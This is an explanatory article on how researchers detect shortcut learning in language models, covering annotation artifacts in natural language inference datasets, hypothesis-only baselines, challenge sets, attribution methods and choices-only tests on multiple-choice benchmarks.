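# Behavioral tests and attribution as ways to detect shortcuts in language models

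## Shortcuts in language models and two ways to look for them

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text to predict words. People use these models for tasks like answering questions, sorting reviews or judging whether one sentence follows from another, and they measure success by counting right answers on a test. This count can mislead because a test may contain cues that happen to go with the right answers, and a model that has learned those cues will score well without doing the task. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks and fail under more demanding conditions.

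The problem is also called Clever Hans, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany in the early 1900s by tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was watching the questioner, whose face and posture relaxed at the right number of taps. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied the horse's name to machine learning.

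Researchers look for shortcuts in two ways. A behavioral test needs only a model's inputs and outputs. The investigator changes the input, or withholds part of it, and checks how the answers change. Attribution starts from an answer and computes which words, training examples or internal parts of the model produced it. Much of this work began on models that are now old and small, but the problem remains. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, still treat it as a current problem in large language models.

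### Natural language inference

Many of the early studies used a single task, natural language inference (NLI). Each example consists of two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The task is to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the pair is neutral. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, give an example with the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." Three hypotheses go with it:

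| Hypothesis | Correct label | Why |
|---|---|---|
| There are at least three people on a loading dock. | entailment | One woman and two men make three. |
| A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | neutral | The premise gives no motive for the sale. |
| A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | contradiction | People who sell sticks take money for them. |

The example comes from SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, which contains about 570,000 sentence pairs. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes how it was made. About 2,500 crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) saw photo captions without the photos. For each caption, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Tying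 both sentences in a pair to one scene removes an ambiguity, because a report of a boat sinking in the Pacific contradicts a report of a boat sinking in the Atlantic only if both concern the same boat. For about a tenth of the pairs, including the whole test set, four more workers chose a label, and the correct label is the one that at least three of the five people chose.

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, repeated the procedure with premises from ten kinds of written and spoken English. Their dataset, MultiNLI or MNLI, has 433,000 pairs. They valued the task because they thought its only hard part was representing the meaning of sentences thoroughly. A model that uses a shortcut can score well without grasping that meaning.

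A program that does NLI is a classifier, which takes in text and returns one of a fixed set of labels. Developers train it on many labeled examples rather than writing its rules by hand. Training adjusts its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the correct ones, and developers then test it on examples they kept out of training.

BERT, the model in many of the early shortcut studies, is trained in two stages (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). In pretraining, the model learns from books and Wikipedia to fill in words that the developers have masked, using the words on both sides of the gap. In fine-tuning, the developers add one output layer and train the whole model further on labeled examples of a particular task. For NLI, the model receives the premise and hypothesis together as one sequence. BERT is a stack of layers, and each layer contains several attention heads,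 units that control how much the processing of one word draws on each of the other words.

### Artifacts in data and shortcuts in models

Crowd workers who have to write many false sentences fall into habits, such as adding "not" to a true sentence. Gururangan and colleagues call the resulting patterns annotation artifacts. An artifact is a pattern that correlates with a dataset's labels because of how people made the dataset, but is not part of the task. It does not make any single example wrong. The sentence about the woman not taking money is a valid contradiction, but too many of the dataset's contradictions resemble it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) add in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that checking examples one by one cannot reveal an artifact, because it appears only across the dataset as a whole.

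A shortcut, by contrast, is a property of a model. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a decision rule that a model has learned from its training data and that nobody would expect to hold if the data shifted slightly.

Ordinary testing does not reveal shortcuts. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) points out that developers usually split one dataset at random into training and test parts, so the cue is equally present in both. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of pictures of stars and moons in which the stars are always in the top right or bottom left corner. A program could sort the pictures by shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. If the test pictures were made the same way, the scores would not show which of these rules the program had learned.

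A dataset can contain an artifact without the model learning a shortcut from it. Even if many contradictions in the training data contain negation, the model still has both sentences available and may learn to compare them. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare the model to a person who learns a task from examples that would allow cheating. The person has to cheat if the context is removed, but may still learn to do the task properly if it is present. When Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote premises so that the correct label changed, the NLI model they examined followed the new premise in most cases, but not all.

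A shortcut can also come from pretraining, without any annotation artifact. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes language models that tend to affirm a hypothesis if it appeared in their pretraining data, whatever the premise. For example, that George Bush resided in Texas does not entail that he is a politician from Texas, but such a model is more likely to answer "entailment" because the conclusion is familiar from pretraining. The paper also describes a shortcut from pretraining that is based on word frequency. Specific verbs are rarer than general ones and usually entail them, as "sprint" entails "run", so word frequency alone often points to the right answer.

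*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes misleading correlations by their origin. Some are world-induced. For example, waterbirds really do appear mostly against water, so a program meant to recognize the bird can rely on the background instead. Others are sampling-induced, as when a photographer's signature happens to appear only on the pictures of waterbirds. The word-frequency rule resembles a world-induced correlation, and the crowd workers' "not" resembles a sampling-induced one.

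### An imaginary classifier

Suppose a classifier labels every pair whose hypothesis contains "not" a contradiction, and handles all other pairs properly by comparing the two sentences. In its training data, "not" is associated with the contradiction label. The classifier gets all three bamboo-stick hypotheses right. With the same premise, it mislabels "The woman is not alone", which the premise entails, and "The two men are not brothers", which the premise neither entails nor contradicts. Each method for finding shortcuts would give a different result for this classifier.

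A partial-input baseline is a model that gets only part of each example. Feng and colleagues describe the steps: choose the part to keep, cut every training and test example down to it, train a new model from scratch on what remains, and test that model. A baseline trained without the premise is called "hypothesis-only". Here it would do better than guessing, as such models do on SNLI, because many contradictions can be recognized by the word "not". That result would be evidence about the data and not about the imaginary classifier, since the baseline would score just as well if the classifier were flawless. A poor score wouldn't show that the data is free of shortcuts, either. Feng and colleagues describe a dataset with a code word in each sentence, where the two code words together determine the label but neither alone provides any information about it.

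A challenge set consists of examples that a model will get wrong if it uses the suspected shortcut. In this case, they are pairs containing sentences like "The woman is not alone", and the classifier would get all of them wrong. A careful investigator also tests matching pairs without "not", in case the model gets these sentences wrong for some other reason. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) takes a similar idea from software engineering, where programmers write many small tests for single functions. It recommends sets of simple sentences, with each set testing one ability, such as handling negation.

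An investigator can also edit the cue in an existing example, preferably without changing the meaning. Removing "not" from the third bamboo-stick hypothesis means the woman is now taking money. The classifier's answer changes, but so does the correct one, so the edit doesn't show whether the classifier relied on the cue. Changing "The woman has company" to "The woman is not alone" is a better test because the correct label is still entailment, yet the classifier's answer changes to contradiction. Ribeiro and colleagues call this an invariance test. It can still miss a shortcut. If "is not taking money" is replaced with "refuses money", the classifier no longer has its cue, so it compares the sentences and answers "contradiction" as before. Matton and colleagues use similar edits as a remedy. A second model rewrites the input so that the cue varies, and they average the first model's predictions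 over the versions.

The reverse procedure keeps the cue and changes the correct answer. If the premise says the woman is giving her sticks away, the hypothesis that she is not taking money follows from it, yet the classifier still returns "contradiction". Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend that dataset makers write such small, label-changing edits themselves. They note that a failure shows a problem, but that a model can pass and still have problems, because nobody can label every sentence near the original.

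*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) groups attribution methods into three families according to what they score.

Feature attribution scores the words of the input. Some methods remove words and record how the answer changes, while others compute how sensitive the answer is to each word. For the third bamboo-stick hypothesis, a good method would give "not" a high score in a model that uses the shortcut, but also in a competent classifier, because "not" makes that sentence a contradiction. The near-zero score for "selling" in the premise reveals the shortcut, and an investigator who looks only at the top of the ranking will miss it. Bastings and colleagues also note that highlighting words is suited to cues that are themselves words. A rule about grammar, or about how many words the two sentences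 share, would be hard to infer from a dozen highlights.

Instance attribution scores each training example by how much it affects the model's answer. The simplest method is to remove one example, retrain the model and record how the answer changes. Retraining for every example takes far too much compute, so most methods estimate the change instead. For the imaginary classifier, the highest-scoring examples would be contradictions about dogs, guitars and football. None would mention bamboo, but every hypothesis would contain "not", and an investigator would have to read the examples to notice the shared word.

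Component attribution scores a model's internal parts, for instance by disabling or altering an attention head and measuring the effect on the answer. It might pick out a few heads that carry information from the position of "not" to the output. Disabling them should make the classifier get "The woman is not alone" right. The scores alone show only where the rule is located, and further experiments are needed to find out what those heads respond to.

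Behavioral tests and attribution overlap, since an attribution method that removes each word in turn and records the answers also needs only inputs and outputs. In practice, they differ mostly in how the change is chosen. To build a challenge set, an investigator has to name a cue, while an attribution method goes through all the words, examples or components and ranks them.

### Faithfulness and three questions

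A ranking is useful for finding shortcuts only if it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did, from plausibility, how convincing it is to people. Suppose a method highlights "selling", "not" and "taking money" in the bamboo-stick pair. A person would choose the same words, so the explanation is plausible. But it is unfaithful, because the imaginary classifier used only "not", and it would wrongly reassure the investigator. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgments of an explanation's quality cannot measure its faithfulness. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and it is always possible to find a case where it fails. Researchers have not settled how to measure that degree. According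 to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available checks rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

Anyone weighing a reported shortcut therefore has three questions to ask:

1. Is the cue in the data?
2. Does the model use it?
3. Would the method have found the cue if nobody had suspected it?

The hypothesis-only baseline answers the first question for the imaginary classifier, and the challenge set answers the second. The third is harder for both methods, especially the challenge set. An investigator running the baseline only has to suspect that the hypotheses alone reveal the labels, but one writing the challenge set must already have thought of "not" as a possible cue. Attribution does not require anyone to name the cue beforehand, but a person still has to recognize it in the output. Feng and colleagues doubt that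 investigators could list every shortcut a model might use. They remark that people who could write down every necessary test would already have a rule-based system that does the task.

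## Hypothesis-only classifiers on SNLI and MultiNLI

The crowd workers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses were given a worked example with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The instructions offered "There are animals outdoors" as the true sentence, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the possible one, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as the false one. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that this example primed the workers. Its true sentence replaces "dogs" with a more general noun and the field with "outdoors", and drops the number. Its possible sentence adds a purpose. All of these habits recur throughout the dataset. They also save time, and Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) remark in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* that the procedure gave workers no incentive to look for less obvious sentences.

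### A classifier without premises

To measure how much these habits reveal about the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained the text classifier fastText on the hypotheses alone. FastText treats a sentence as an unordered collection of single words and pairs of neighboring words. It labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test hypotheses correctly, while always guessing the most common label gets 34.3%. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on the test set with the same genres as the training data and 52.3% on the one with new genres, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label. Two other classifiers did about as well.

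Some of those correct answers are luck. If a classifier could reliably label some hypotheses and guessed at random among the three labels for the rest, it would need to reliably label only about half of SNLI's hypotheses to reach 67%, and about three in ten of MultiNLI's to reach 54%. Those shares are still large for a task that should be impossible without the premise.

To find the words responsible, they computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each word and label. PMI compares how often the two occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

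PMI(word, class) = log ( p(word, class) / ( p(word) × p(class) ) )

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three labels are equally common and that "nobody" occurs 200 times, 190 of them in contradictions and 10 in neutral hypotheses. Contradictions then contain 0.95 of the occurrences of "nobody" and one third of all text. Dividing the first share by the second gives 2.85, and the natural logarithm of that is the PMI, 1.05. A word that favors no label has a PMI of zero.

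PMI can overrate rare words. If "yodeling" occurs only once in the dataset, in a contradiction, its PMI with that label is 1.10, which is higher than the PMI of "nobody". To prevent this, Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to each word's count under each of the three labels before computing PMI. "Nobody" then has an adjusted count of 290 in contradictions out of 500 overall, which gives a PMI of 0.55. "Yodeling" has 101 out of 301, and its PMI drops below 0.01.

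The ranking turned up words like "sleeping" and "cat", which few people would have thought to test.

| Label | Words that point to it | Likely habit |
|---|---|---|
| entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, some, at least, various | Replace a specific word or number with a vaguer one. |
| neutral | tall, sad, popular, first, favorite, because | Add a detail, cause or purpose that the premise leaves open. |
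| contradiction | nobody, no, never, nothing, sleeping, naked, cat | Negate the premise or describe something incompatible with it. |

A hypothesis that someone is sleeping contradicts a premise about almost any activity, and workers probably mentioned cats to contradict the many captions of dog photos. Length is also a cue, since the median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer. Workers seem to have written many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. Every word also occurs in the premise in 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, compared with 0.2% of the others. Only a model that sees both sentences can use this pattern, which other researchers later turned into a challenge set.

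No single word covers much of the data. Each of the five strongest contradiction words in SNLI appears in at most 3.2% of contradictions, but together such cues account for most of fastText's score. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) collected phrases that mostly occur with one label, such as "video games", which occurs with the contradiction label 85.2% of the time. A classifier using only these phrases scored 64.4% on SNLI.

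### Easy and Hard examples

To study models as well as the data, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into examples that fastText had labeled correctly without the premise, which they called Easy, and the rest, which they called Hard. They then trained three of the best NLI models of the time, all neural networks from before BERT, on complete examples and scored them separately on the two groups.

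| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, Easy | SNLI, Hard | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, Easy | MultiNLI, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

(The MultiNLI columns are for the genres that also occur in training.)

"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" concludes that the models rely heavily on artifacts, but the gap between their accuracy on Easy and Hard examples is not enough to show this. A model that used exactly fastText's cues would get every Hard example wrong, because the Hard examples are the ones fastText misclassified. These models got about 70% of them right on SNLI, so they must often have used the premise, or at least cues that fastText had missed. Hard examples may also be difficult for reasons unrelated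 to cues. A worker who avoided the obvious sentence may have written a subtler one. Mislabeled examples will also tend to end up in the Hard group, since fastText will usually misclassify a "nobody" sentence that has the wrong label. A model without any shortcut would lose points on such examples too.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues partly separates these explanations. They removed from SNLI's training data every example with a phrase that went with one label more than 70% of the time, which left 43.8% of the data. For comparison, they made a training set of the same size by removing examples at random. Every telltale phrase in their Hard test examples points to a wrong label, which makes these examples stricter than the original Hard ones. ESIM scored 97.2% on Easy and 64.2% on Hard when trained on the randomly reduced data, and 88.2% and 68.8% when trained on the filtered data. The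 gap therefore shrank from 33 points to 19. Since the test examples and the amount of training data were the same, the cues in the training data must have caused part of the original gap. The remaining 19 points could come from weaker cues or from real difficulty.

Pretrained models do better on the original Hard examples. Liu and colleagues report that BERT scores 80.3% on them and 90.5% on the full SNLI test set, while RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with more pretraining, scores 82.7% and 91.7%.

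### Ten datasets

Poliak and colleagues tested the same idea at the same time on ten datasets. In two of them, people wrote the hypotheses on request. In five, a program or a rule produced the pairs and people only labeled them. The other three were converted from datasets made for other language tasks.

| Origin of the hypotheses | Dataset | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Always the most common label |
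|---|---|---|---|
| Written to order | SNLI | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| | MultiNLI | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| Paired automatically, labeled by people | SciTail | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| | JOCI | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| | ADD-1 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| | SICK | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| | MPE | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| Converted from other tasks | SPR | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| | FN+ | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| | DPR | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The hypothesis-only baseline beat always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. The gains, relative to the score from that guess, were largest on the two datasets whose hypotheses workers wrote to order, which fits the explanation that the cues come from workers' habits. But two of the converted datasets show that cues can also arise without such writers.

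FN+ consists of sentences in which a program replaced a word with a supposed paraphrase. Bad replacements often broke the grammar, as in "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked 200 hypotheses by hand. Of those the classifier had labeled correctly, 88% of the entailed hypotheses were grammatical, compared with only 20% of the non-entailed ones. Grammaticality apparently helped the classifier predict the label. Its score rose even though FN+ contains few frequent words that strongly favor a label, so a ranking of words would hardly have shown this problem.

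In SPR, by contrast, anyone who knows the words can label the hypotheses "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient" without a premise. The hypothesis-only baseline beat the best published result on SPR, which was 80.6%. Poliak and colleagues hesitate to call this the same kind of flaw, because the classifier had learned a regularity of the world.

### Competency problems

If some cues are legitimate knowledge, investigators need a rule for deciding which correlations are artifacts. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose a strict one in *Competency Problems*. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single simple feature, such as the presence of a word, gives any information about the label. With three labels, each should have a probability of one third given any word.

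By this standard, the correlation between "experts" and "sentient" is spurious, and so is even the link between "amazing" and praise in film reviews. "Amazing" does predict praise, and anyone who only wants to sort reviews should use it. But a competent reader knows that the word can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, and judges the whole sentence. The standard is therefore an assumption about what a test of language understanding should require, and people with other purposes can reasonably reject it.

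Their account of how artifacts arise is a simple model of biased writing. Imagine a writer who draws examples from an unbiased source with two labels, 0 and 1. Whenever a certain word turns up with label 0, the writer discards the example with probability r and draws again. All the label-1 examples with that word survive, but only a share 1 − r of the label-0 examples do. Among the surviving examples with the word, label 1 then has the probability

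1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

Without bias, r is 0 and the result is one half. If the writer discards half of the unwanted examples, r is one half and the result is two thirds. As r approaches 1, the result also approaches 1. The formula doesn't depend on the number of examples, so collecting more data from the same writers doesn't change the bias and only makes it easier to detect.

For detection they use a standard statistical test:

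z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here p̂ is the share of a word's occurrences that carry a given label, p₀ is the share expected without bias, and n is the number of occurrences. With the invented counts, "nobody", which has 190 of its 200 occurrences in contradictions, gets a z of 18.5. "Yodeling", which occurs once, gets 1.4, far below the threshold of about 5 for testing SNLI's 28,000 words at once. If a common word like "to" had 4,000 of its 10,000 occurrences in neutral hypotheses, its PMI would be only 0.18, which would put it far down a PMI ranking, but its z would be 14.1. In the real data, "to" and "for" have the highest z for the neutral label, presumably because of the purpose clauses, and "there" has the highest for entailment.

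Gardner and colleagues also looked for an effect on a model by giving single-word inputs to a version of ALBERT (a compact relative of BERT) fine-tuned on SNLI. The model assigned a label 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points more probability for the 50 words with the highest z for that label than for the 50 words with the lowest. They concede that one-word inputs are very unnatural and may not reflect how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

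### What a low or a high score implies

A dataset can contain shortcuts even when a hypothesis-only baseline scores low, though dataset makers often declare a dataset sound on the basis of a low score. Feng and colleagues showed this in principle with the code words they hid in both sentences, and they also found a case in SNLI. Their BERT classifier reached 70.1% accuracy from hypotheses alone and 88.3% with full premises. When they added only the premise's last noun to the hypothesis, accuracy rose to 74.6%, and the model solved 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only version had got wrong.

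One of these examples has the hypothesis "The young boy is crying." Given only this hypothesis, the model answered "entailment", but adding the word "camera" changed its answer to "contradiction", the correct label. The most similar training examples have premises about children smiling at a camera. A dataset maker who kept only examples the hypothesis-only model could not solve would have kept this one as hard.

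On SICK, the baseline of Poliak and colleagues did no better than always guessing the most common label. In *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) instead trained a hypothesis-only model on SNLI and tested it on SICK. Its AUC, which measures how well a model ranks examples by their probability of having a label, was 0.625 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so SICK's hypotheses do contain usable cues. The cues may not have shown up in accuracy because a model can rank examples better than chance and still give all of them the most common label.

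The mistaken inference persists in *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures. The paper reports hypothesis-only scores of 21% to 29%, below the 33.3% it treats as chance, and concludes that its examples require reasoning over both sentences. These are F1 scores, which combine how many of a label's examples a model finds with how often it is right when it gives that label. If the labels are equally common and the score is an average over them, a model that always gives the same answer gets about 17%. The low scores may therefore mean only that the models mostly gave one answer. Poor data can also lower the scores, because models can't predict careless labels from the hypotheses. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) describes new ways of collecting examples that lowered hypothesis-only accuracy, but warns that lower overall data quality may be the reason.

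A high hypothesis-only score does not show that models trained on the full examples ignore the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger tested whether they do, using RoBERTa on SNLI. They picked examples that a simple or hypothesis-only model had labeled correctly, so that the hypotheses were likely to contain cues, and rewrote 300 premises to change the correct label. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert," moving the girl in the premise from a lush green field to the Sahara changed the correct label from contradiction to entailment.

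RoBERTa answered 76% to 90% of the edited examples correctly for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. Each figure is based on 50 examples. The average is about 73%, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. A model that used only the hypothesis would have repeated its original answers and scored zero, so RoBERTa clearly used the premise. It did not do so reliably, although some of the edited examples may be harder.

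In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) reached a less favorable result on MultiNLI with a test that needs no rewriting. They took examples that a model had labeled entailment or contradiction and replaced the premise with one from a random other example. The hypothesis "The other men were shuffled around" might now be paired with the premise "The dog barked." The correct answer becomes neutral, and a model that keeps its old answer has apparently relied on the hypothesis. Twelve models fine-tuned on MultiNLI changed their answer in only 46.9% to 81.8% of cases. On RTE, a smaller dataset on which hypothesis-only models gain little, the models changed their answer in at least 97% of cases.

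Testing models on random sentence pairs doesn't work for SNLI, because only 70% of the random pairs checked were really neutral. In SNLI, both sentences are taken to describe the same scene, so two captions about different men usually count as a contradiction. The test also misses models that compare the sentences only by counting shared words, since random pairs share few.

These two findings are compatible. Srikanth and Rudinger kept each new premise on the subject of the hypothesis, while Elazar and colleagues paired unrelated sentences. MultiNLI's workers wrote every hypothesis for its premise, so models trained on it have seen few unrelated pairs and may never have learned the right answer for them. When Elazar and colleagues added random pairs labeled neutral to the training data, the share of answers that one model, T5-large, changed rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, and its ordinary accuracy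 stayed at 89.3%. The model could have merely lacked such examples before, or it could have relied on the hypothesis until the cues stopped working.

Their results for GPT-3, a much larger model that they did not fine-tune, show that higher accuracy can conceal the problem. With no solved MultiNLI examples in its instructions, GPT-3 changed its answer 92.9% of the time. With three examples per label, it was more accurate but changed its answer only 62.0% of the time.

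### Hypotheses written by language models

If the habits of hurried workers cause the artifacts, having a language model write the hypotheses might avoid them. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave the SNLI workers' instructions to three models from 2023, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Each model wrote hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs per model and dropped a fourth model, PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77% of its labels. They then trained a hypothesis-only BERT classifier on each dataset.

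| Author of the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only accuracy of BERT |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% |
| Llama 2 | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 96% |

The models repeated themselves far more than the workers had. "Swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of the total. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, a fuller version of the work, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave a simple classifier only the ten most informative words of each dataset. Its accuracy exceeded 60% on all three model-written datasets, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label.

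GPT-4's hypotheses contain some of the same cues as the workers'. A classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, higher than on SNLI's own. The instructions also primed GPT-4, as they had the workers. The words that give labels away include "There" for entailment, "catch" for neutral, and "sitting" and "couch" for contradiction, all of which appear in the instructions' sentences about the two dogs.

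The comparison isn't quite fair to the models. Thousands of people wrote SNLI's hypotheses, while a single model generated those in each of these datasets. The workers could also ask questions and read advice against reusing a sentence, whereas the models generated each set of hypotheses without access to the others. Proebsting and Poliak used a single prompt and no filtering, and a more careful procedure might do better. They also leave open how much such cues would harm a model trained on the full examples.

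### Removing the cues

Deleting the Easy examples from the training data to remove artifacts creates new ones, as Gururangan and colleagues explain. In the SNLI data that Poliak and colleagues counted, hypotheses containing "no" are labeled contradiction 84% of the time. Deleting those contradictions would leave "no" only in neutral and entailed hypotheses, and a model could learn that a hypothesis with "no" is never a contradiction. Deletion would also remove many examples that depend on the fact that a dog is an animal, which an NLI model ought to know. Gururangan and colleagues therefore suggest balancing the cues across the labels.

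Zhang and colleagues tried to do this with weights. They estimated how probable each example's correct label is given the hypothesis alone, then weighted the example by the inverse of that probability. A "nobody" contradiction with a probability of 0.95 gets a weight of about 1, and a rare "nobody" entailment with a probability of 0.02 gets a weight of 50, so small errors in low probabilities have large effects. With the plain formula, the AUC of a hypothesis-only model on SNLI fell from 0.85 to 0.48, slightly below chance, which suggests that some cues now pointed to the wrong label. A small correction to the formula raised the AUC to 0.53. DIIN, trained with the corrected weights, improved from 73.8% to 75.4% on Hard examples but fell from 93.5% to 80.7% on Easy ones.

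Adding examples can also leave a cue behind. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) describes a validation set with examples from a language model that break the link between certain phrases and the contradiction label. In the original data, "nobody is" always marked a contradiction. In the new set, it marks contradiction and entailment equally often. The phrase still rules out neutral, the third label, so a hypothesis-only model could get half of these examples right instead of a third, although the paper concludes that the phrase has lost its predictive power. Neutral examples also make up only a sixth of the combined set, so guessing either of the other labels is right more often than before.

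*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) reports results for a version of the weighting approach. "Product of experts" usually refers to combining the predictions of two models, but the method as described gives less weight to training examples on which a hypothesis-only model is confident. Accuracy on SNLI fell only slightly, from 89.3% to 89.1%, while the share of answers that agreed with the hypothesis-only model's fell from 49.85% to 45.0%.

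That second result depends on how accurate the hypothesis-only model was, because even a flawless NLI model agrees with it whenever it is right. Mathew gives its accuracy as 57.7% in the text and 45.8% in a table. If all the figures come from the same test examples, 57.7% is impossible. The reweighted model, which is 89.1% accurate, would then have to agree with it on at least 46.8% of the examples, but the reported agreement is 45.0%. If the accuracy was 45.8%, a flawless model would agree with it 45.8% of the time, so the reweighted model shows no excess agreement. But 45.8% is far below the 67% that fastText reached on SNLI in 2018, so the hypothesis-only model missed many of the dataset's cues, and the method does not reduce the weight of examples whose cues it missed.

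## Multiple-choice questions answered without the question

A hypothesis-only classifier has to learn a dataset's cues from thousands of labeled examples, but a large language model can take a test without such training, so an investigator can delete part of each item and ask for an answer. Most of this work uses multiple-choice benchmarks, which are popular because a program can grade them. In a choices-only test, the model gets the answer options but not the question. With four options, random guessing is right 25% of the time.

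A large language model may get a higher score by using cues in the options, by having memorized the test, or by inferring the missing question and answering it. A higher score has fewer possible explanations for a simple classifier like fastText, which learns only from its training examples.

An item from ARC, a benchmark of school science questions, illustrates all three. The question is "If you throw each one of these things away, which will decay fastest?" and the options are "A glass bottle", "A metal can", "A plastic bottle" and "An apple core". The apple core is the only option that isn't a container and the only one that starts with "An", so a model can answer correctly by picking the odd one out, without any knowledge of decay. If the item was in its pretraining data, a model may have memorized that the answer is D. A model could also infer that the question is probably about decay,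 because people throw all four things away and only one of them rots. When researchers prompted the model Mixtral to guess the question, it wrote "Which of the following is most likely to be biodegradable?" and chose the apple core. A model that reaches the answer this way uses the same knowledge that the item tests.

### Separating the explanations

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, first showed that large language models can pass choices-only tests after seeing only a few solved examples. They tested Llama 2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral and the much smaller Phi-2 on ARC, MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a short description). Each model first saw 5 to 25 solved examples, also without questions. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and dataset, the model did significantly better than always choosing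 the most common answer letter. The largest margin was 33 percentage points, for Llama 2 on HellaSwag, with a score of 58.5%.

HellaSwag is a special case because people wrote its correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so style alone may give the answer away. In a test for such cues, T5-Large, an older and smaller model trained on the options alone, reached 72.1% on HellaSwag but stayed close to the baseline on ARC. The larger models' success on ARC therefore probably depends on knowledge from pretraining, although a stronger classifier might have found cues that T5 missed.

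To test for memorization, Balepur and colleagues gave the models each question and asked for the letter of the answer, but either repeated the correct answer as all four options, left the options blank, or omitted them. The models beat the baseline only once, and barely, so they are unlikely to have memorized the letters. But a model that hasn't memorized that the answer is D may still have memorized the words "An apple core" and select them when they appear among the options. This test would not detect that.

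The next experiment tested whether models could recognize the correct option without seeing the others. The models judged each option separately as true or false, again without the question. If a model accepted several options including the correct one, its score was one divided by the number it accepted. Accepting only the apple core and the metal can, for example, would earn one half. A model that rejected everything got 0.25, the same as for a random guess, and one that accepted only wrong options got zero. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse than when they saw all four options together, so they apparently compared the options with each other. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with one option at a time, which suggests that the individual endings contain cues.

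Finally, the models had to write a question to fit the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this worked about as well as the plain choices-only test. The researchers read 50 of the ARC items that Llama 2 got right this way. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the invented question, and 42% of those questions had the same meaning as the original. None matched it word for word, which is evidence against memorization. Among 50 items that Llama 2 got wrong, no answerable question matched the original.

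Llama 2 can thus infer some questions when told to, but it may not do so when asked only for a letter. If it did, the two procedures should succeed on the same items. Their agreement across all models and benchmarks was only moderate, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.32 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

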